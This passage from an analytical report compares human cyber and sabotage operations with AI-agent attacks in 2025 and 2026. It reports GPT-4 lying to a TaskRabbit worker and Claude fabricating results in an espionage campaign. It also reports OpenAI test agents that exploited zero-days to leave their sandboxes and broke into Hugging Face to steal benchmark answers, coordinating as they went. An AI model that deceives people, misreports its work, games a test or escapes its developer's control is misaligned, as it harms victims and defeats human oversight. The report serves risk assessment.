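An AI agent might also have more time than Russia did. In a reply to a critic, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyberattacks become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A government at war can't wait years for a result, but an agent without a deadline could if nobody shut it down first.

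Testing is harder to speed up because it takes equipment as well as skill. An agent would have to get real devices through other people or rely on a simulation. Researchers already test AI agents on simulated industrial plants, but a simulation's accuracy is limited by the attacker's knowledge of the real site. The attack on the relays failed because of how one type of equipment handled addresses, and it would have succeeded in a simulation that left out that detail.

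Defenders are short of skilled people too. All three companies found the intruders months before the first blackout, and a competent team that acted on the discovery could have prevented the blackout. AI could do some of the work for both defenders and attackers. Which side it would help more depends on who uses it first and how well, and that can't be determined from the Ukrainian cases.

Workers can restore power by closing breakers by hand, however skilled the attacker is and whether it is a human or an AI. To keep the power off for weeks, an attacker would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace, and do it at many sites before the crews understood what was happening. Sandworm tried to cause such damage at one substation, two and a half years after its first emails to the power companies, but it used the wrong addresses for the relays. With the right addresses it could have disabled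 them, but damage would still have required a fault on the lines while they were unprotected.

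## Acting through other people: North Korea's remote workers and saboteurs hired online

Some of the attackers in Ukraine got in through a captured employee or an insider. An AI agent would have to find its helpers online and pay, persuade or deceive them. Two governments already do a great deal of this. North Korea pays people abroad to help its workers hold remote jobs at companies there, and Russia pays people in Europe to set fire to buildings.

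### Employees who were somewhere else

North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen, borrowed or invented identities. Those who are hired do the work, mostly programming, and hand over most of their pay to the state and their superiors. Some of the money goes into weapons programmes.

The most detailed estimate of the scheme's size comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea (DPRK). Its report *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers are abroad, mainly in China, and another 450 to 1,200 are in North Korea. It estimates that they earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives only the top of that range,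 "nearly $800 million".

The higher figure, $800 million a year, is hard to reconcile with the number of workers. The monitoring team gives an average wage of $10,000 a month for workers abroad and thinks those at home may earn about the same. At that rate, 3,200 workers would bring in $384 million a year. To reach $800 million, they would need to average $250,000 each a year, which is close to the most that American officials say any individual earns. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) cites a lower typical range from the same team, $3,500 to $10,000 a month, which would make the total smaller. The team calls its count conservative, so there may be more workers, but revenue is probably nearer the bottom of the team's revenue estimate.

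The companies at least got some software for the salaries they paid. The more serious problem is that they give the workers credentials, which the workers can use to steal without having to break in. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned that workers had copied sensitive data from their employers and extorted them with it. The monitoring team also attributes several cryptocurrency thefts in 2024, most of them worth less than $6 million, to IT workers.

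### What a pair of hands costs

An American company usually sends a new employee a laptop and expects it to connect from an American address. A programmer in China can't receive it, so somebody in the United States has to accept the laptop, plug it in and install software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. Investigators call a home full of such computers a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies under 68 stolen identities, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. The companies included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. When agents searched her house in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, which she had labelled with the company and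 identity that went with each. She had also shipped 49 devices overseas, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for all this work, Fortune (2025) reported. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes the cases of two men who ran smaller laptop farms. They took a larger share of the money but still earned little for the risk.

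| Helper | American companies deceived | Money the scheme brought in | Helper's pay | Helper's share | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | more than $17 million | $176,850 | about 1% | 102 months |
| Erick Prince | more than 64, with others | more than $943,000 | $89,000 | about 9% | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | $15,100 | about 6% | 18 months |

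Knoot's victims spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in wages. The companies in Prince's case spent more than $1 million.

North Koreans now pay Americans for a wider range of services as employers have become more careful. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes a new FBI advisory on this work. Helpers appear on camera, attend job interviews, give fingerprints and take drug tests. Some have threatened companies in person. According to The Record, a spokesperson for the freelance hiring platform Upwork described a case in which someone came to the workplace and appeared to be doing the job while a North Korean was secretly involved.

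Some North Koreans also outsource the remote part of the job, hiring freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the programming (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). In those cases someone else attends the interview and writes the code, while the North Korean mostly manages other people by message. An AI agent would need the same things from other people, because it has no face, fingerprints or postal address of its own. The North Korean cases suggest that it could buy them for a modest share of the earnings.

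### Easy to catch and easy to replace

The people who help North Korea's remote workers are clearly a weak point, because they have addresses to which the victims post computers. An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". That slightly overstates their importance, because the workers also hold jobs in other countries without any American involvement.

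American investigators have caught many of them. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop hosts to be sentenced within five months. Another pair, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, helped place workers at more than 100 companies and generated over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to the workers, received a five-year sentence, according to the department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. In September 2026, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The next month, prosecutors announced charges against 14 people over jobs at more than 70 companies, which had paid about $3 million.

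Those cases, excluding Didenko's, total roughly $26 million over several years, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the workers earned in 2024 alone. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the Texas investigation, expected the raids to have only a limited effect. North Korea can find another host, and it looks for people with money troubles, who are easier to recruit.

Not all of these people know whom they are working for. Greig reports that the recruiters typically pose as Chinese or other East Asian nationals who need a temporary presence in America, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war. The requests sound mundane, and a host may believe the story while realising that the arrangement is somehow dishonest. That makes it harder to distinguish running an errand from joining a crime, and this ambiguity would be just as useful to an AI concealing that it was an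 AI.

### Bybit: $1.5 billion, and how to spend it

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. This was the largest reported cryptocurrency theft in history. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a group the agency calls TraderTraitor.

The hackers reached Bybit through a software developer at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose software Bybit used to control its reserves. According to the monitoring team, they probably posed as recruiters and sent the developer malicious code disguised as a test for job applicants. This gave them access to Safe{Wallet}'s systems, where they changed what Bybit's staff would see on their screens. The staff gave the hackers control of the reserves while thinking they were approving a routine internal transfer. The theft depended on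 deceiving people at both companies, and the hackers don't seem to have needed anyone there in person.

If stolen cryptocurrency counts as property loss, the Bybit theft is the clearest case of a remote attack that passed the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm. It had only one victim, and anyone can look up the transfers in a public ledger, although their dollar value depends on the price that day.

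The harm to Bybit's customers was much smaller than the sum suggests, because the company covered their losses and stayed in business. Weaker exchanges robbed by the same group suffered more. DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, closed after losing $308 million in 2024. WazirX in India stopped normal operations after losing 45% of its users' assets. North Korea stole more than $2 billion in 2025, according to US State Department figures in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

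Converting stolen cryptocurrency into usable money took many more people than stealing it. The monitoring team found that North Korea had converted all of the Bybit money into ordinary currency by September 2025. Its hackers generally rely on private brokers (many of them Chinese), North Koreans living abroad, and other people's bank accounts. The team identified at least 15 Chinese banks that North Korea had used to move money from thefts or IT work. Brokers can deal with clients remotely, so the process doesn't strictly require meeting in person. But North Korea built these relationships over years, and a new attacker would start without them.

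A theft from the online game Munchables in March 2024 shows what can happen without that network. Someone who was probably a North Korean IT worker used their job as a developer on the game to take cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million. They managed to cash out only $6,220, and gave the money back the next day after talking to the creator of the network the game ran on. 38 North points out that their skills suited software development rather than laundering.

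An AI agent with good hacking skills could end up in the same position. But it might need less ordinary currency than North Korea does, since some companies accept cryptocurrency for renting servers and some people accept it for their work. North Korean officials have begun to do without cash too. In 2025 one of their buyers planned to pay almost $1 million for an armoured vehicle in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar. However, the company that issues this stablecoin can freeze it, and exchanges can refuse coins they recognise as stolen. An agent that earned its money lawfully, or received it as donations, would avoid most of these problems.

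### Saboteurs hired by message

Russia's intelligence services have hired strangers to put up graffiti, photograph military sites and start fires. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats and suspected spies after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russian handlers then increasingly recruited local people for this work, often through the messaging app Telegram. Russia denies involvement.

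In the most dangerous known operation, someone sent four parcels containing incendiary devices from Vilnius, Lithuania, in July 2024. One caught fire at a DHL hub in Leipzig, one at a warehouse in Birmingham and one in Poland, while the fourth failed to ignite. Lithuanian prosecutors linked the plot to Russian military intelligence and later named 15 suspects, who they said had received their instructions over Telegram. Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, told the German parliament that only luck had kept the Leipzig parcel on the ground when it ignited, and that the plane would have crashed if the parcel had been in the air. A cargo plane carries only a few people, so a crash would probably have killed fewer than 50 unless it hit a populated area, but it would certainly have caused serious harm.

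Two months earlier, on 12 May 2024, a fire had destroyed the Marywilska 44 shopping centre in Warsaw, which housed about 1,400 shops and stalls. Nobody died. A year later the Polish government announced that Russian intelligence had ordered the fire and that someone in Russia had directed the people who set it. Hiring arsonists gives a remote actor a way round one of the main limits on hacking, because a burnt shopping centre can't be back in use the same evening, as a blacked-out substation can.

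Reported pay in these cases ranges from a few dollars for graffiti to thousands of euros for arson. Lithuanian prosecutors said the handlers had promised two Ukrainian teenagers €10,000 and an old BMW for attacks that included setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024. A court sentenced one of them, who was 17 at the time, to more than three years in prison.

The handlers got poor work for that price. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old small-time drug dealer, had arranged the attack after contacting the Russian mercenary group Wagner on Telegram. Earl's contact complained that the men had gone ahead too soon and could have done a better job with more coordination. One of the men had filmed the attack on his phone. Police arrested Earl three weeks later,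 and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

Counts of these operations depend heavily on what researchers include. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. By March 2025 the Associated Press had found 59 incidents since the invasion of Ukraine that Western officials blamed on Russia or its allies, but its total also included cyberattacks, propaganda and espionage. The failure rate is harder to estimate, because police may never connect a successful fire to Russia and governments don't announce every plot they stop. In most known cases somebody got caught, which may make the recruits look less competent than they are.

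Even so, this cheap labour has obvious faults, because the handlers can't train recruits properly, watch them work or trust them to keep quiet. The handlers can tolerate these faults because they are in Russia, where they are rarely arrested, and a steady supply of people will take the next job. An agent on a server would have some of the same protection, since its recruits couldn't lead the police to a person. But they could lead investigators to an account, and the company running the agent could then switch the agent off, which is a risk a foreign government doesn't face.

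### What AI agents have paid people to do

The best-known early example of an AI getting a human to help it comes from OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. In a safety test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

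The testers, from the Alignment Research Center, gave GPT-4 a lot of help. One of them suggested using TaskRabbit, and a human carried out the model's instructions in the browser because the model had no tool for browsing. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. The testers concluded that the model was not effective at acquiring resources or copying itself without help, so the episode was evidence only that a model could deceive a worker during a job that people helped it run.

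Later agents needed less help, but most of what they asked people to do was harmless. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and the shop lost money. Claude could also ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The staff had agreed to take part and knew they were dealing with an AI. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened so that agents could hire members of the public for tasks in the physical world. A Wired reporter who signed up that month found that most of the jobs on offer were publicity for AI companies, so people with something to sell were behind at least some of the "agents".

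Agents can also be unreliable at paying people. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had inserted instructions into its input. A dishonest recruit might find it easier to steal from such an agent than to do the job.

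Finding someone who will knowingly commit a crime is harder than hiring someone to restock a fridge, because an accomplice risks prison and can't go to court if the employer doesn't pay. Marino and Juels think that agents could solve the payment problem with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release a payment automatically once certain conditions are met. Neither side could back out, so the accomplice wouldn't have to trust the agent or even know that it was an AI.

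The argument is sound but limited, because it rests on a possibility rather than on actual cases. A smart contract also needs reliable confirmation that the job was done, which is much easier to get for a data transfer than for an errand in the street. Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges can identify their customers and that some issuers can freeze funds. The European cases also suggest that trust in the employer isn't the main obstacle, since many people have committed arson for a stranger on Telegram who offered them no guarantee. A guaranteed payment would probably attract more of them, but it wouldn't make them better at the work.

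There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of an AI agent, acting on its own, recruiting someone who knowingly helped it commit a serious crime. The agent that used fake identities in 2026 to get people to install malicious code was deceiving its targets, not hiring them. Deception takes fewer resources than recruitment and doesn't require finding anyone willing to break the law, but the people deceived may stop helping as soon as they understand what is going on. Chapman, by contrast, knew that the employers were being deceived and kept the laptops running until the FBI arrived.

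## Attackers who hand the work to AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Many criminals and spies now use AI agents, though there may be no well-documented case of an agent hiring a criminal. In the best-known attack of 2025, people still approved every important step. By November 2026, Google had found an intrusion in which it believes no person approved any step. Agents in 2026 have mostly got in through weak passwords and known vulnerabilities, and none of the reported attacks seems to have done serious harm.

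### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state had targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

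The group built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the operators claimed to be security staff doing defensive tests. Claude searched the targets' networks for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

People chose the targets, then approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and the final selection of data to take.

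Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which came at several per second, far faster than anyone could type. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, taking data from a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and a person 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples, much less than the 10 to 20% that the overall estimate leaves for them. Choosing targets and fixing problems may account for the difference, but Anthropic doesn't explain its calculation. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the program.

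A share of the working hours is a poor measure of who was in charge, because the hours of preparation would have led to nothing if the operators had said no during those few minutes.

They also had a practical reason to check, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because somebody had to verify all of Claude's claims.

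### How far to believe Anthropic

Several security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic also named no victims, so outsiders had little to check.

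Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* is less critical. The research firm considered the attack much more sophisticated than earlier uses of AI by hackers, but wrote only that it "borders on being agentic". MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, describes human operators who used Claude to automate their work. Anthropic made a stronger claim, calling the attack the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

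Anthropic benefits commercially when its model looks powerful and its security team looks alert, but it was also admitting that its product had helped spy on governments and had made up some of the results. The exact percentages are doubtful, but the attacks of 2026 make it much easier to believe the basic claim that agents did most of the technical work.

The agents' skill is harder to judge. If "a handful" means about five, they got into about one in six of the 30 target organisations, but nobody knows how many a team of human spies would have entered in the same time. Large technology companies and government agencies are usually better defended than Vastaamo was, so even a few successes suggest real skill. But the group used almost entirely ordinary, freely available tools, and it apparently passed its access to other teams once the first intrusions succeeded.

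### An intrusion with no human in the loop

Over the next year attackers delegated more work to AI. In May 2026 Google identified an attacker with a working exploit for a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google describes it as the first zero-day exploit it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

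By September, agents were doing much longer stretches of work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably motivated by money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system from start to finish.

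On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported an intrusion that Google's analysts believe had no human in the loop at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which combines several agents and language models. The system monitors widely used software for security fixes, identifies the vulnerability each fix closes, and attacks computers that don't have the fix yet.

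The researchers' evidence comes from a server that the operators had left exposed. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the server held data stolen from victims and tools for searching networks and breaking into accounts. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because comments in the code were in Russian. It didn't name a group or a state, or disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

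The software and the stolen data together are good evidence that the system worked. They are weaker evidence that nobody stepped in, because software found on a server shows what it can do without a person more reliably than it shows what its owner did while it was running. Google's more precise claim is that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a way in and using it. This is narrower than claiming that a whole attack ran without people, since somebody still had to install the system and pay for the language models. One of its files contained instructions for this person on where to enter the access keys.

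Google was also struck by how much evidence such tools leave behind. They work quickly and make little effort to hide.

### What the zero-day counts can show

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. If exploited zero-days turned up independently at 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen by chance about once in 37 years. They aren't independent, because one group may use several in the same campaign, but a jump this large probably reflects a real change.

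AI agents were not necessarily responsible for the increase. The count covers all attackers, including those who found their zero-days by hand, and it would also rise if defenders got better at detecting zero-days. exploit_agent can't explain the increase, because it waits for a fix to appear, and a vulnerability with a fix is no longer a zero-day.

A more direct sign of AI's effect on the supply of exploits came after 21 October, when developers fixed two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Within days people had published hundreds of supposed exploits for them, according to Otto, but most didn't work and AI had probably written them. Anthropic saw the same fault in 2025, when Claude claimed successes it hadn't had.

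False claims matter less in an attack like exploit_agent's, though, because the system can check whether an exploit works by trying it, and the operator loses little if it fails. There is no such simple test for whether a stolen document is important. That may be why attackers could remove people from the break-in sooner than from the rest of the operation.

### ARTEX and the warnings of autumn 2026

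Most official warnings that autumn were about attackers with much less custom equipment. Many of these attackers used ARTEX, a free program that turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands for a team of AI agents. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October, after criminals started using it.

By the time ARTEX was withdrawn, there were too many copies to stop it from spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and companies testing their own security, so this isn't a count of attackers.

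JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert on ARTEX that the FBI issued on 13 November. The FBI said that people with minimal technical expertise could now attack many organisations at once, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting a victim to gaining an administrator's powers in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another group compromised customers of a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 connected organisations. The FBI reported only attempted sign-ins to these accounts, so the number of actual victims could be far smaller.

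On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of such tools. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes "largely automated cyberattacks" on government, law enforcement and several kinds of critical infrastructure since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not agents that surpass human minds, as readers of Yudkowsky or Ord might assume. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

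Unlike Anthropic in 2025, the bureau published a long list of internet addresses connected with the attacks. But it named no victims or suspects and announced no arrests. Skinner also reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but that word is too vague for comparison.

Switzerland has given the clearest figures. On 24 November its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed cases. Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* states that the attackers had got into the victims' systems in every case it knew of. Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, said on television that there had been five attacks and four break-ins, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. Nobody has explained the difference,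 though a fifth case may have come in between the two statements. Three of the five attacks were on operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. Schütz said there had been no major outages, and the attackers are unknown.

Four out of five isn't the agents' success rate, because some of the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is far more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The agents may have tried hundreds of Swiss companies that never knew about it.

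Italy issued a stronger warning in the same week, but it is harder to assess. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) summarises a bulletin from CSIRT Italia, the national incident response team. In cases the team observed itself, agents broke into "a large number" of systems within a few hours, adapting within seconds and working in parallel without human input. The British agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which caused downtime for online services.

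### What "autonomous" means in each case

These organisations use "autonomous", "automated" and "AI-assisted" for attacks that differ considerably in how much people did. It helps to ask separately whether a person or an AI chose the targets, approved each stage and did the technical work.

| Case | Choice of targets | Approval of each stage | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | people | people | 80 to 90% by the model |
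| exploit_agent, 2026 | unclear, but the victims suggest an interest in French websites | apparently nobody | agents find and exploit vulnerabilities |
| ARTEX attacks, 2026 | people set the objective | little or none required | agents, from first search to data theft |
| Swiss cases, 2026 | not public | not public | "with the assistance of an AI agent" |
| Italian cases, 2026 | not public | no human input while the agents ran | agents |

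The biggest change between 2025 and 2026 is in whether a person had to approve a break-in. The Chinese group's program waited for approval before it broke in, whereas exploit_agent did not. Approval took only minutes, but it gave a cautious attacker the chance to call off something excessive.

People haven't given up the choice of aims. In every case in the table, somebody wanted secrets, money or access and started a program to get it. The FBI's description of ARTEX makes this explicit, since the program needs little from people after they set the objective but does need the objective. ThreatRoundup goes further and reports that people also supervise the attacks while they are running. That may be true of many operators without being true of all of them. (OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, had no instruction to attack it.)

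These cases strongly support the premise, in the argument from human attackers, that AI agents have enough skill. An AI agent can now find a way into a real organisation and take its data without a skilled person directing it. The cases give much weaker support to the premise that agents lack nothing else they would need. The operators supplied the servers, accounts and money, and presumably planned to sell or use what the agents stole. An agent acting for itself would have to arrange all of that too.

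### Great speed and ordinary weaknesses

The agents have succeeded with ordinary methods. The Swiss NCSC lists default passwords, easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities among their ways in. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. The FBI adds that the agents combine several small mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems, none of which looks serious alone, until they have administrator control. Patient human hackers do this too, but few have the patience to try it on every neglected supplier portal and forgotten staff website that a company owns. ARTEX is especially good at finding these sites.

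Attacks now move too fast for a person to respond in time, and the advice to defenders reflects this. The Swiss agency now wants organisations to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, which many companies would find very hard. The FBI recommends that systems cut off stolen credentials and infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

Maschmeyer's point that hurried attackers are easier to detect still holds, because the agents set off many alarms. But detection helps the victim little if the agents copy the data before anyone reads the alarms. In a theft that takes three hours, speed can replace secrecy, as it did for the worms that infected most of their victims before anybody could react. Speed is not enough for an attack that needs months inside a power company, or one that has to keep the power off after the engineers know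 about it.

So far the harm has been ordinary. The South Korean thefts affected about twice as many people as the Vastaamo leak, but financial institutions' customer records are probably much less damaging than therapy notes. There are no public reports of a death, a loss near $100 million or a long interruption of an essential service. In Switzerland the agents got into two infrastructure operators, with little effect. The NCSC hasn't disclosed whether the agents reached any industrial control systems or only office computers, and Sandworm's experience in Ukraine suggests that attackers who break in still have much to do before they can cause a blackout.

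This record is hard to rely on because it covers only a few months, and the harm from a break-in often emerges late. Synnovis needed more than a year to work out whose data it had lost. Most of the attackers who used agents also seem to have wanted data, which they could get without shutting down any systems.

Attackers who get in by ordinary means can still do great damage. The $3.1 billion attack on Change Healthcare began with stolen credentials and a poorly protected portal, and agents are now very quick at finding such openings. Most weak passwords lead to nothing so valuable, and a human attacker has to be lucky to find one that does, but agents let an attacker try many more.

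## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. They attacked the company to help themselves pass the test. Unlike the agents that criminals and spies used, they were not run by anyone who wanted anything stolen.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

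The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but hadn't told them to leave the sandboxes.

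Tens of thousands of agents started work on the tasks from 7 July. The best outside account of what they did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

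OpenAI says in its technical report that it trained the research model to be highly persistent. Persistence is usually useful, but many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's creators think that nobody could solve 30 to 40% of them with the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. (If the creators are right, the models must have reached some of their "correct" answers without using the intended vulnerability.) Agents stuck on such tasks, with enough computing time to keep going for days, looked for other ways to pass.

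### How the intrusion unfolded

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, and resumed testing one day before the agents got out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but they decide that it needn't stop |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI repairs an internal system that agents had taken over and overloaded, then resumes testing |
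| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 10 July | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts an investigation |
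| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |

The agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting zero-days in other software that OpenAI was running.

METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they shared what they found and divided up the work, and a few of them directed many of the others. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets for its users. They went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together) in less than 13 hours.

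Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, in a timeline that *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. Most of the actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The total is nearly three actions a minute for four and a half days, a pace that a large team of people could match. It is also only about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, so either the recovered logs miss much of the work or many agents contributed very little. The group shouldn't be thought of as 700 skilled hackers. Its strengths were that the agents kept working through thousands of failed attempts and that a breakthrough by one was soon available to hundreds of others.

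### What they took and what it cost

The agents took credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems, including its cloud services and staff messaging platform. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The only other customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied part of the private data into a public dataset.

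Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, and the company also checked its published software and found it clean. The agents did alter a private code repository, but the change was never used. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services, but only read the contents of two.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents had entered, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The cost does not seem to be public, but nothing suggests that it was close to $100 million.

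OpenAI may well have lost more than Hugging Face did. It stopped using the research model altogether and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days just to read the evidence. But OpenAI chose the delays as a precaution, so they are poor evidence of how much an intruder can destroy.

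The intrusion therefore wasn't serious harm by the working definition. OpenAI's models evaded their developer's control, which is one of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists, but they did only a tiny fraction of the damage that the law's threshold requires. In the Bybit theft, by contrast, North Korea's hackers stole more than $1 billion without any AI escaping anyone's control.

### What the agents were after

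The intrusion first appeared to be simply an attempt to steal test answers. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, it said the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its August technical report still described agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Hugging Face had reached the same conclusion from its own logs.

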